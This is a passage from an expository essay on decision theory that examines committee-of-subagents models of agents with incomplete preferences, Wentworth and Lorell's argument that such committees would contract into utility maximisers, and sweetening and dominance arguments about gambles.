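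Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, apply a stricter test. The representative's preferences over totals must correspond to a weighted average of the individuals' utilities for what they each receive. This requires every individual's utility to be linear in what they receive, so that the tenth apple adds as much as the first. In an earlier version, they point out that many of the utility functions economists commonly use don't meet the conditions.

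A representative agent that correctly predicts the market's choices can still misrepresent what people want. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers one situation to a second, but every person it represents prefers the second. A single utility function can therefore fit a group's behaviour without describing any preference its members share.

A market is only partly like a committee with vetoes. A trader can refuse a trade that would leave her worse off, but she can't stop other people from trading in ways that hurt her. If a newcomer sells cheap bread, for example, the local baker loses customers and can't veto the sales. Wentworth's model therefore fits exchanges that need everyone's consent much better than it fits changes in prices.

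### Does every combination have to be an option?

One published definition of a vetocracy is stricter than necessary for the construction. It requires the agent's order to be a *product* of complete rankings, one for each member. This means that every combination of positions in those rankings must correspond to an option, and that one option is at least as good as another if every member ranks it at least as high.

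Wentworth's four pizzas meet this definition because each member has two positions, with or without its topping, and the pizzas are the four combinations. The set {A+, A, B} does not meet it. You get the number of options in a product by multiplying the number of positions in each ranking. Three is prime, so one member would need three positions and any others would have one each. The order would then be a complete ranking, with no gap between A and B.

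Adding A− brings the number of options to four, but the definition still fails, because a product of two rankings with two positions each has one option that beats all the others, and nothing in the standing example beats B. Any product of finite rankings contains an option that every member ranks top. An agent that fits the definition would have a clear favourite whenever every option was available, so the definition excludes agents that can't decide between their best options.

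The argument needs only an embedding, which places each option in a product and allows empty positions. With the utilities from the first table, A+ is at (3, 2), A is at (2, 1) and B is at (1, 3). The other six positions are empty, including (3, 3), which would give both members their highest utility. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) reports that the smallest number of rankings needed for such an embedding always equals the order dimension. Replacing "product" with "embedding in a product" therefore repairs the definition without enlarging the committee.

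With infinitely many options, a member may have a complete ranking but no utility function. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* gives the example of a lexicographic order, which ranks options by one quantity and uses a second only to break ties. If both quantities can be any real number, the order is complete and needs only one member. But a utility function would have to give each value of the first quantity its own separate interval of utilities, and the number line doesn't have room for that many intervals. Wentworth's restriction to finitely many states therefore ensures that every member has a utility function, as well as keeping the committee finite.

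### One agent, many possible committees

The agent's preferences don't determine which committee we should use to model it. Suppose it can't rank any of X, Y and Z. We could model it as a committee of two members, one with the ranking X, Y, Z and the other with Z, Y, X. We could also use a committee whose two members have the rankings Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y. Both committees veto every change, so they behave identically. But everyone's second choice is Y in the first committee and X in the second. This difference could matter if the members bargained, because the two committees might agree on different compromises.

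With Bradley's theorem, which Petersen uses, we don't have to choose the committee's members, because every completion of the agent's preferences is included. This is a reasonable way to represent an agent without adding arbitrary detail, but it can make the committee much larger than necessary. The agent with the 16 vouchers has 720,720 completions, not counting those with ties, yet a committee of two can represent the same preferences.

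A different model of subagents has a similar problem. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, and treat a higher probability as a stronger preference. To combine subagents, they multiply the probabilities that the subagents give to each outcome, after raising each to a power that reflects the subagent's weight. They then rescale the results to add up to 1. They prove that one can split any agent of this kind into any number of distinct subagents. For example, two different pairs of equally weighted subagents combine into the same agent:

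| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First pair, subagent 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First pair, subagent 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second pair, subagent 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Second pair, subagent 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Combining these subagents amounts to adding up their utilities with fixed weights, so none of them holds a veto, and the combined agent has a single utility function and no gaps in its preferences. Lee and colleagues also prove that a combination can make every subagent better off by its own standards only if there are at least three outcomes. They accept that their model's subagents need not match any identifiable part of a neural network.

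A committee with vetoes also needs a default option to keep when its members disagree, and that option can become unavailable. If job A is about to end and the members can't agree on a replacement, the unanimity rule gives them no way to decide.

Even when there is a default, an agent with a preferential gap between it and another option may not keep the default. In the single-sweetening pump, a DSM agent swaps A for B and the committee refuses, although both have the same strict preferences and the same gaps. The members' rankings therefore describe both agents' preferences correctly, but the veto rule predicts only the committee's behaviour.

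Wentworth goes further and suggests that the argument gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people consist of competing parts that negotiate with one another. He would bet that if we could work out someone's preferences from a complete brain scan, we would find several optimisers rather than one. He may be right, but the construction gives little support to this view, because it produces a committee for every agent with acyclic preferences over finitely many states, whatever the agent is like inside.

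The committee's members might only be criteria. Someone who compares jobs by money and leisure can have the same gaps in their preferences as a committee of two, without having one part that plans for money and another that plans for leisure. To show that the parts were agents, we would need evidence that each had some beliefs or plans of its own, and a list of the trades the person accepts and refuses doesn't provide it.

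## Whether committee members would trade away their vetoes

In the single-sweetening pump, a committee with vetoes keeps A when it could have had A+, which every member prefers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, objected to Wentworth's model on these grounds. He thought competent members would notice what they were losing and reach an agreement.

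Soares and Wentworth discussed a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, and two possible trades. In one, Alice gives up a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so neither trade happens. If they accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would be back where he started. Soares expects them to accept both, after which Alice gives Bob one of the peppers.

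Wentworth replied that this requires side payments at something other than the market price. Soares thinks the traders don't need side payments if they don't yet know which trade is coming. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether they are offered a trade that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain about $500,000, whereas neither gets anything if each vetoes any trade that costs them a dollar.

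Soares admits that the traders' utility functions alone don't determine how to divide such gains, because the functions have no common unit, so the traders also need some shared idea of what is fair. He also accepts that many existing systems pass up sure gains. For example, a pancreas and a thalamus both use energy, but they don't negotiate over it. His objection concerns members who can make agreements and want the gains.

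### A contract to give up vetoes

In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell turn the objection into a general argument. Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could sign a contract to drop both vetoes. The committee would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

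Sometimes this simple contract is enough. Suppose David and John start with cheese and get three offers, each of a topping picked at random from the five. With their vetoes, each has an expected utility of 3.02. Without them, David's rises to 3.06 and John's to 3.10.

The contract can also be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that they hold mushroom and get an offer of anchovy, and a 0.9 chance that they hold anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni. David will then usually be the one who has to give way:

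| Contract | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Both drop them | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| John drops his, David drops his with probability 1/9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

David refuses to drop his veto outright, but both he and John gain if a random device decides whether he has to. If he has to drop it with probability 1/9, the chance of ending up with anchovy stays at 0.9, and pepperoni replaces mushroom as the other possible outcome. Both would accept this contract however slightly they prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

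### Why only a utility maximiser would be stable

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. A, A+ and B fit this description. The general argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent's preferences over A, A+ and B are strongly incomplete. Let it adopt a preference for B over A with probability p, and a preference for A+ over B with probability q.
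2. The chance of ending up with B rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q.
3. Set both probabilities to 1. If B is now less likely than it was under the vetoes, keep p at 1 and lower q. At q = 0, B is more likely than it was under the vetoes. By the intermediate value theorem, some q in between gives B exactly its old probability. (If B starts out more likely, keep q at 1 and lower p instead.)
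4. B's probability is then unchanged, and some of A's probability has moved to A+. Every member of the committee prefers this.
5. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences therefore has a reason to change them. An agent without strong incompleteness already maximises a utility function, so only utility maximisers are stable.

In the pizza example, the chance of anchovy is 1 − 0.9q once John has dropped his veto. It falls from 1 to 0.1 as q rises from 0 to 1, and equals 0.9 at q = 1/9.

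Step 5 needs its own proof. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y and has no preference between X and Z. It must then have a preference between Z and Y, because otherwise the three options would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer Y to Z, since by transitivity it would then prefer X to Z. So it prefers Z to Y. We can therefore sort the options into ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group and every option in a higher group preferred to every option in a lower one. Assigning higher numbers to more preferred groups gives a utility function.

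Any preferential gaps that remain within a group behave like indifference, because a gap that survives a small improvement to one option is strongly incomplete by definition. For example, if the random device lets David keep his veto, the committee has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but it ranks both above mushroom and below sausage. A function that gives pepperoni and anchovy equal utility represents this committee, provided that the committee needs some small incentive to swap one for the other.

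The argument assumes there is some chance that someone will make the relevant offers. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, q has no effect, and David has nothing to give John in return for dropping his veto. Wentworth accepts that the agent then has no reason to prefer the contract to its original preferences.

### Vetoes as a Prisoner's Dilemma

The members also have to keep the contract once they know which offer they have received. In one version of the argument, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

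Suppose a committee is equally likely to have the egg and get an offer of the album plus a dollar (B+), or to have the album and get an offer of the egg plus a dollar (A+). One member values the egg at 10 and the album at 0, and the other values them the opposite way. Both value a dollar at 1. Each decides beforehand whether to use their veto, with these expected utilities (the egg lover's first):

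| | Album lover gives up veto | Album lover keeps veto |
|---|---|---|
| Egg lover gives up veto | 6, 6 | 0.5, 10.5 |
| Egg lover keeps veto | 10.5, 0.5 | 5, 5 |

If both members keep their vetoes, the committee ends up with the egg or the album, each with probability 1/2, and if both give them up, it has the same chances plus an extra dollar. But each member gains at least 4 by keeping a veto, whatever the other does, so both will keep them unless they have some further reason to cooperate.

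The usual ways out of a Prisoner's Dilemma apply here too:

- **Enforcement.** If the members can bind themselves before the offer comes, neither can go back on the deal. *Why Not Subagents* assumes this.
- **Repetition.** Once the egg lover knows that the committee has the egg, giving way costs 9. If breaking the deal ends cooperation for good, the cost is 1 per later round on average, so the egg lover keeps the deal only if they expect at least nine more rounds.
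- **Similarity.** Two members who reason in the same way may expect to make the same choice. They would then compare 6 with 5. Whether a player should reason like this is controversial in decision theory.
- **Transparency.** If the members are programs that can read each other's code, each can give up its veto on condition that it can prove the other will.

The last of these looks circular, since each program needs a proof about the other before it gives up its veto. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb removes the circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs give up their vetoes. If it is provable, each program finds the proof and gives up its veto, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement,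 and both programs give up their vetoes.

Members of one agent may meet these conditions more easily than separate people do. A person's earlier and later selves reason alike and know a lot about one another, and copies of a program may be able to read each other exactly. But this helps only if the members are agents that can make such deals, rather than criteria such as money and leisure.

### Trading without foresight, contracting with it

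John and David accept a swap only if neither dislikes the immediate result, but when they negotiate the contract, they consider every offer they might get. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency in *Why Not Subagents*. They think it makes sense if something outside the committee, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, sets the committee up in advance.

They also suggest giving the members foresight while they trade. The contract then has to value each pizza with later trades in mind. Suppose many vegetarians are about to offer sausage for mushroom. Mushroom is now worth up to 4 to both John and David, and a contract that turns mushroom into pepperoni would make both worse off. Because these values change with time and new information, the contract can't rely on a fixed ranking of pizzas, and the members would have to agree on a policy for updating the ranking.

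Thornley objects that an agent with foresight doesn't need the contract, because the Caprice Rule already avoids the loss. The rule does avoid it in the pizza example if the agent can randomise between plans. Keeping both vetoes is worth 2.8 to David and 1.1 to John. The randomised plan is better for both, so the rule forbids keeping both vetoes. The agent may still choose freely among the remaining plans, and it can choose differently next time.

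This is the most serious problem with the stability claim. The argument shows that an agent has reason to stop following the veto rule, but not to fill the gaps in its preferences. The gain comes from coordinating its choices, which the agent can do without adopting a new preference.

For an agent that can't plan, Thornley answers with a case in which two pumps are equally likely. One leads from B to A+ and the other from A to B+, and a designer can't reduce the 0.5 chance that the agent's first choice is wrong.

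But the chance of a dominated result is a poor measure of how well the agent does, as Thornley himself points out for agents with complete preferences. Suppose an agent values A− at 0, A at 10 and A+ at 11. Taking A− has a 60% chance of leading to an offer of A+ and a 40% chance of leaving the agent with A−. Always taking A− instead of A lowers the chance of a dominated result from 60% to 40%, but it also lowers the agent's expected utility from 10 to 6.6.

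The same point weakens the two-pump case. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at its first choice and again if it gets a second offer. It ends up with A or B with probability 3/8 each, and with A+ or B+ with probability 1/8 each. The designer can keep the first toss but make the agent always accept the second offer, which gives all four outcomes probability 1/4. In the money–leisure example, this change raises the agent's expected utility from 5.125 to 5.25 at both w = 0.4 and w = 0.6.

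The agent still makes the wrong first choice half the time, but the designer has moved probability from A to A+ and from B to B+, which is the kind of improvement Wentworth and Lorell predict. The new agent also has complete preferences: it ranks A+ and B+ equally, and both above A and B. So the two-pump case shows that settling the *first* choice doesn't help, but it isn't a counterexample to the contract argument.

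### Disagreements about offers, and the cost of a deal

The randomised contract depends on John and David agreeing about how likely the offers are. Suppose David still thinks there is a 0.1 chance that they will hold mushroom, but John thinks the chance is 0.5. John then expects to give way half the time, so he won't drop his veto unless David drops his with a probability of at least 1/2. David won't accept a probability above 2/9, so they would not both sign any contract of this form.

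Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might save the deal. John and David could bet on which pizza they will hold. If John pays David $1 if the pizza is anchovy and David pays John $3 if it is mushroom, David expects to win 60 cents and John expects to win a dollar. But they can make this bet without giving up their vetoes. To complete the committee's preferences, they would have to make the bet conditional on dropping the vetoes, and Wentworth and Lorell don't show that a suitable package always exists.

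Even when members agree about the offers, negotiating a deal can lose them more utility than the deal gains them. In the original example, both John and David gain from any contract in which John drops his veto and David drops his with a probability between 1/18 and 2/9. If negotiating reduces each member's utility by more than 0.1 units, no such contract benefits both. The members might also dislike bargaining or leaving the matter to chance, and the table of pizza utilities doesn't include these preferences.

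Within the range, David wants a low probability and John a high one, so each has a reason to hold out. The problem is worse if they don't know each other's utilities. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every trade that would benefit both without an outside subsidy.

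The contract that keeps anchovy's probability fixed avoids part of this difficulty, because it benefits both members as long as they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Neither has to know how strongly the other prefers it. They may still fail to agree if one insists on better terms. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this, concluding that the committee will end up as a utility maximiser unless bargaining breaks down.

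They also draw a consequence for economics. If a market has no representative agent, its traders are passing up gains, and someone could earn a share of those gains by arranging the missing contracts. So they ask why economists who deny that markets have representative agents haven't become rich this way. A fair answer is that the contracts may cost more to design and explain than they would bring in. Gains can go unclaimed for a long time if claiming them requires thousands of people to agree on probabilities.

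### When it matters how the agent got there

Some vetoes protect things the agent values only because of its history. Suppose a couple is going to have a child, and chance will determine which one. Beforehand, they have no preference among the possible children. After their daughter is born, they would refuse to have her replaced by a different child, even for money.

If we treat the possible children like the egg and the album, the couple is passing up a sure gain and should agree in advance to accept any such replacement that comes with some money. Hardly anyone would agree to this, because the replacement would erase a person who already exists.

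A defender of the contract argument could object that this misdescribes the outcomes. Having a second child in place of one who was wiped out is very different from having had that second child all along. Once we distinguish the two, the offer isn't a sweetened version of anything the couple could have had, so they give up no sure gain by refusing it. This is a good reply, but it limits the argument to cases where the agent doesn't care how it reached an option. Wentworth originally proposed the committee partly to model agents that do care.

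### The utility function that would result

The function that numbers the groups only ranks the options. It doesn't determine how the committee would choose between *gambles* on pizzas. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that covers this case, and Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give a precise statement of it. Suppose that every member, and the group as a whole, maximises expected utility over lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the group. These conditions hold exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' functions:

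u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where none of the weights θ is negative and γ is a constant that makes no difference to the group's choices.

For the pizza committee, let David's weight be d and John's j. Pepperoni then has utility 2d + 3j, anchovy 3d + j and mushroom d + 2j. The committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy if d is less than 2j, and anchovy above mushroom if j is less than 2d. So for both members to drop their vetoes, each must have less than twice the other's weight.

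When the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, David rejects that contract. Both members can do better than with their vetoes only if David's weight is exactly twice John's. The weighted sum is then 6.7 with the vetoes (2 × 2.8 + 1.1). It is 7 if John drops his veto, however often David drops his, because pepperoni and anchovy have the same utility for the committee. The utility function therefore doesn't determine the probability of 1/9, which John and David have to settle by bargaining.

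The weights also depend on the offers the members expect. If the chances were 0.9 for mushroom and 0.1 for anchovy, David would always drop his veto, John would drop his with probability 1/9, and John would have twice David's weight. Two committees with identical members could therefore maximise different utility functions if they signed their contracts in different circumstances.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't identify a fair set of weights. It even allows David a weight of zero, in which case the committee does whatever John wants. It also gives the committee no reason to complete its preferences, because it assumes they are already complete. Danan and colleagues drop that assumption and show that a group can respect its members' unanimous preferences and still leave some pairs of options unranked, even if every member has complete preferences. The group's preferences then correspond to a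 set of weighted sums of its members' utilities instead of just one. If the set includes every choice of non-negative weights, the group, like a committee with vetoes, ranks one option at least as high as another only when all its members do.

The members must also agree about probabilities. Danan and colleagues report that Harsanyi's result becomes an impossibility result when the options depend on uncertain events and the members have different beliefs about those events. So even if John and David found a bet that made up for their disagreement about the offers, they couldn't in general combine their preferences into a single utility function with a single set of probabilities.

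## Gambles and imprecise probabilities

Planning over a series of trades can protect an agent with gaps in its preferences, but it can't help when the agent makes only one choice, between two gambles, and then receives whatever it wins. Several philosophers argue that an agent with such gaps has to give up a plausible principle about risk, and some conclude that the gaps are a mistake.

### Two boxes and a dollar

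The best-known case comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010). Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two prizes goes into which of two closed boxes, and then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. With the egg and the album as prizes, and B+ for the album plus a dollar, the boxes contain the following:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
| Plain box | B | A |

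The agent doesn't know how the coin landed. The sweetened box gives it equal chances of A+ and B+, and the plain box gives it equal chances of A and B, so the sweetened box offers the same chances of better prizes. But if the coin landed heads, the agent is choosing between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, between B+ and A. It can't rank either pair, so however the coin landed, it doesn't prefer the prize in the sweetened box to the one in the plain box.

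Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state the two principles that conflict here:

- **Stochastic dominance.** An agent must prefer gamble G to gamble G′ if, for every possible outcome X, G is at least as likely as G′ to give it something it ranks at least as high as X, and for some outcome G is more likely to do so.
- **Statewise maximality.** If an agent may rationally lack a preference for the outcome of G′ over the outcome of G in every state of the world, it may also lack a preference for G′ over G.

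Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the sweetened box, but statewise maximality permits it not to. This conflict can't arise if preferences are complete, because an option that is never worse is then always at least as good.

An agent with a multi-utility representation prefers the sweetened box. For any utility function u in its set, the sweetened box beats the plain one by

½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)],

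which is positive because the agent prefers each prize with the extra dollar. It makes no difference how u ranks the egg against the album. With the two jobs as prizes, and B+ as the job with 11 units of leisure, the sweetened box is worth 5.5 at both w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, and the plain box is worth 5.

Hare calls this way of choosing prospectism. According to *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019), Hare cautiously prefers it to comparing the boxes state by state.

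The usual definition of stochastic dominance goes wrong when a ranking is incomplete, a result by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) note in *Share the Sugar*. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of jobs A and B. Another gives equal chances of (15, 0), which is better than A and at least as good as B, and of (0, 0), a job with neither money nor leisure. Both gambles have a 1/2 chance of something at least as good as A, and the same chance of something at least as good as B. Only the second can give (15, 0), so the definition favours it. But the first gamble is worth 5 at both weights, while the second is worth only 3 at w = 0.4 and 4.5 at w = 0.6. We can fix the definition by also comparing the chances of getting something at least as good as A *or* B, which are 1 for the first gamble and 1/2 for the second. This stricter test still favours Hare's sweetened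 box.

### Would a better-informed agent care?

The main argument for permitting the plain box is that the agent wouldn't prefer the sweetened box if it knew how the coin had landed, whether heads or tails. It is therefore hard to see why the agent must prefer the sweetened box before it knows.

Francis and Gustafsson argue against the principle that an agent may always adopt an attitude it is certain it would have with full information. In a simpler pair of gambles, one gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other gives A on heads and A+ on tails. With full information, the agent would certainly not be indifferent, because it would know which gamble gives the better prize. But before the toss it should be indifferent. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet would, with full information, prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can be rational to decline both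 beforehand. Anyone who relies on deference therefore has to explain why it applies to a lack of preference and not to these other attitudes.

Another defence of the plain box holds that principles about gambles matter only because they help us get outcomes we prefer. The agent is certain that taking the sweetened box won't get it an outcome it prefers to the one in the plain box. One could make this precise by counting a state in favour of a gamble if the agent prefers that gamble's outcome there, and treating the state as neutral if the agent has no preference. But this rule produces a cycle when three states are equally likely:

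| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1, and the agent can't rank them in the other two states, so the rule favours G₁. By the same reasoning it favours G₂ over G₃ and G₃ over G₁. All three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes, so an agent with a multi-utility representation is indifferent between them.

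Doody rejects another common argument for permitting the plain box. The argument starts from the claim that an option is permissible if it is at least as good as every other in every state. It concludes, by analogy, that an option is also permissible if it is *no worse* than any other in every state. Doody replies that when two options are each at least as good as the other in every state, they are equally good in each, so nothing that matters depends on which one the agent takes. But two options that are merely no worse than each other can differ a great deal.

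Doody still thinks that prospectism faces a serious problem, because it sometimes requires an agent to take an option that is never better than another and is sometimes worse. For example, adding a dollar to B in G₂ produces a new gamble, G₂+, which gives A, A+ and B+. The agent prefers G₁'s outcome in state 1 and can't rank the outcomes in states 2 and 3. But G₂+ offers the same chances as G₁ with a better version of B. At w = 0.4, G₂+ is worth 5 and G₁ is worth 4.8. At w = 0.6, they are worth about 5.67 and 5.53. Prospectism therefore requires the agent to choose G₂+, although the agent knows that G₁ won't turn out worse and might turn out better.

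Doody thinks that knowledge is a compelling reason to allow G₁. Francis and Gustafsson reply that it would then also be a reason to *prefer* G₁, and that preferences based on it would lead to the cycle. The reply has force, but one can avoid the cycle by insisting that the reason justifies only permitting G₁.

### Reasons that cancel out

Francis and Gustafsson propose looking at the considerations behind the agent's preferences. An agent that can't rank a lawyer's career against a poet's may still care about pay, which favours law, and fulfilment, which favours poetry.

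In the jobs example, if the coin landed heads, taking the sweetened box gets the agent 11 more units of money and 10 fewer units of leisure than the plain box. If it landed tails, the agent gets 10 fewer units of money and 11 more of leisure. The two states are equally likely, so on average the agent gains half a unit of each. This gain makes no difference under statewise maximality, which depends only on whether the agent has an overall preference in each state.

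They also have a more formal argument, which uses transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle. The Sure-Thing Principle says that an agent comparing two gambles should ignore any states in which they give the same outcome. Call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between X and Y if it doesn't care which of two equally likely states gives X and which gives Y. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z. Take three equally likely states, and write (X, Z, Y) for a gamble that gives X in the first, Z in the second and Y in the third.
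2. The agent is indifferent between (X, Z, Y) and (Y, Z, X), because they agree in the second state and only swap X and Y in the others.
3. Swapping Y and Z gives (Z, Y, X), and swapping X and Y then gives (Z, X, Y). The agent is indifferent at each step, so by transitivity it is indifferent between the first gamble and the last.
4. The first and last gambles both give Y in the third state. Ignoring that state leaves (X, Z) and (Z, X), so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z too.
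5. Now let X be an apple, Z an orange and Y poison. The apple is better than poison in every respect the agent cares about, so the agent should be coin-flip indifferent between them. The same is true of the orange and poison.
6. By step 4, the agent is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if it can't rank them.

In Hare's case, this makes the plain box as good as a box that gives A on heads and B on tails. The sweetened box is better than that box in both states, so by transitivity it is better than the plain box.

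Someone who wants to keep statewise maximality could deny step 5, but then they would have to say it matters which side of the coin brings the poison. They could instead reject the Sure-Thing Principle or transitivity. Both are hard to give up, and rejecting either also means abandoning the multi-utility representation, which requires both. Hare's case is therefore a much better argument against statewise maximality than against gaps in preferences.

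### Can a gamble be better if none of its outcomes is?

*Negative dominance* is a weaker principle than statewise maximality. Under it, one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The sweetened box meets this condition because it contains A+ if the coin landed heads, the plain box contains A if the coin landed tails, and A+ is better than A.

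In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman shows that negative dominance, though hard to deny at first, conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. He develops a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance and drops independence.

Francis and Gustafsson describe a choice between pay packages that makes the conflict concrete. One offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Suppose the agent values both goods linearly and thinks a day's holiday is worth somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000:

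| Package | Value if a day is worth $1,000 | Value if a day is worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 and 35 days | $195,000 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 and 55 days | $155,000 | $320,000 |
| $200,000 and 5 days | $205,000 | $220,000 |
| Coin toss between the last two | $180,000 | $270,000 |

The agent can't rank the first package against either possible result of the toss, but it prefers the first package to the toss itself. It has a good reason for this preference, since on average the toss gives $10,000 less and five fewer days, but negative dominance forbids the preference.

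Agents with multi-utility representations can thus violate negative dominance while still obeying stochastic dominance. The toss between X and Y also violated negative dominance, because it beat the compromise option Z under two utility functions even though neither X nor Y was better than Z.

### Two people and one coin

Lotteries that affect several people provide a further argument against incompleteness. The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Harvey Lederman and the economist Dean Spears revised *Share the Sugar* in 2025 under the title *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. They argue against incompleteness in how good outcomes are, both for individuals and morally, rather than against gaps in an agent's preferences as such. They combine negative dominance with a weak form of the *ex ante* Pareto principle, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows the result. Under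 this principle, one lottery is better than another if it gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one. In the 2024 version, the principle applies only if each person is equally likely to exist under both lotteries.

Suppose A is an artist's life and B is a banker's, and that neither is better for the person who lives it, nor are they equally good. A+ is the artist's life with a little more income. One toss of a fair coin decides what happens to Maya and Tom:

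| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Maya gets A, Tom gets B | Maya gets B, Tom gets A |
| Lottery 2 | Maya gets A+, Tom gets A | Maya gets B, Tom gets B |

The conflict follows in a few steps:

1. Lottery 1 gives Maya equal chances of A and B, and Lottery 2 gives her equal chances of A+ and B, which is better. Tom has equal chances of A and B under both. By the Pareto principle, Lottery 2 is better.
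2. Write (A, B) for the outcome in which Maya gets A and Tom gets B. It differs from (A, A) only in Tom's life and from (B, B) only in Maya's. Since A and B are incomparable, (A, B) is incomparable with both outcomes. The same holds for (B, A).
3. A small enough improvement leaves options incomparable, so (A+, A) is also incomparable with (A, B) and (B, A).
4. Neither outcome of Lottery 2 is therefore better than either outcome of Lottery 1. By negative dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.

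Adding up the job values for the two people reproduces the conflict. Lottery 1 is worth 10 at both weights, whichever way the coin lands. One result of Lottery 2 is worth 8.4 at w = 0.4 and 12.6 at w = 0.6, and the other is worth 12 and 8, so neither beats 10 at both weights. But the lottery's average does, at 10.2 for w = 0.4 and 10.3 for w = 0.6. An evaluator who adds up each person's good and uses a set of utility functions therefore satisfies the Pareto principle and gives up negative dominance.

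#### Testing the premises

Step 2 assumes that if two lives are incomparable, so are two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives one person lives. An egalitarian might instead rank (A, A) above (A, B) because (A, A) gives both people the same kind of life. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the small improvement can be moved to Lottery 1. The Pareto principle would then favour Lottery 1, even though its outcomes are less equal, and the conflict would return. If variety makes outcomes better, the original example already produces the conflict, since the outcomes of Lottery 2 are less varied.

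One could also object to step 3 by arguing that (A+, A) is better than (A, B) because it is better for Maya and no worse for Tom. Tarsney and colleagues point out that reasoning like this leads to cycles. Thornley made the same point about uncertain offers, with the two sides of a coin in place of Maya and Tom.

Some serious objections to the Pareto principle don't depend on incompleteness, and would apply just as much if every pair of lives were comparable. Suppose one lottery uses a coin toss to give two people either 1 unit of wellbeing each or none, while a second uses it to decide which of them gets slightly more than 1 and which gets none. The second lottery gives both people a slightly better prospect, but it guarantees inequality, so some egalitarians prefer the first. Other critics doubt that a prospect can benefit anyone, because a life doesn't go better just because of how it might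 have gone.

The two principles can also conflict when outcomes are completely ranked, if there is no limit on how many people might exist. Consider a lottery over infinitely many states with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, each two thirds of the one before. In the first state, one person exists and has a wellbeing of −1. In each later state, everyone from the state before exists with a wellbeing of 1, and a new group, one person larger than all of them together, has −1:

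| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with wellbeing 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| People with wellbeing −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In one lottery, every possible person has a 2/3 chance of a good life if they exist, but the total is certain to be −1. In a second lottery, with all the signs reversed, that chance is only 1/3, but the total is certain to be 1. The first lottery is better according to the Pareto principle, but negative dominance rules this out if the total is what matters. So at least one of the principles isn't universally true. This weakens an argument that relies on both, even though that argument involves only two people and one coin.

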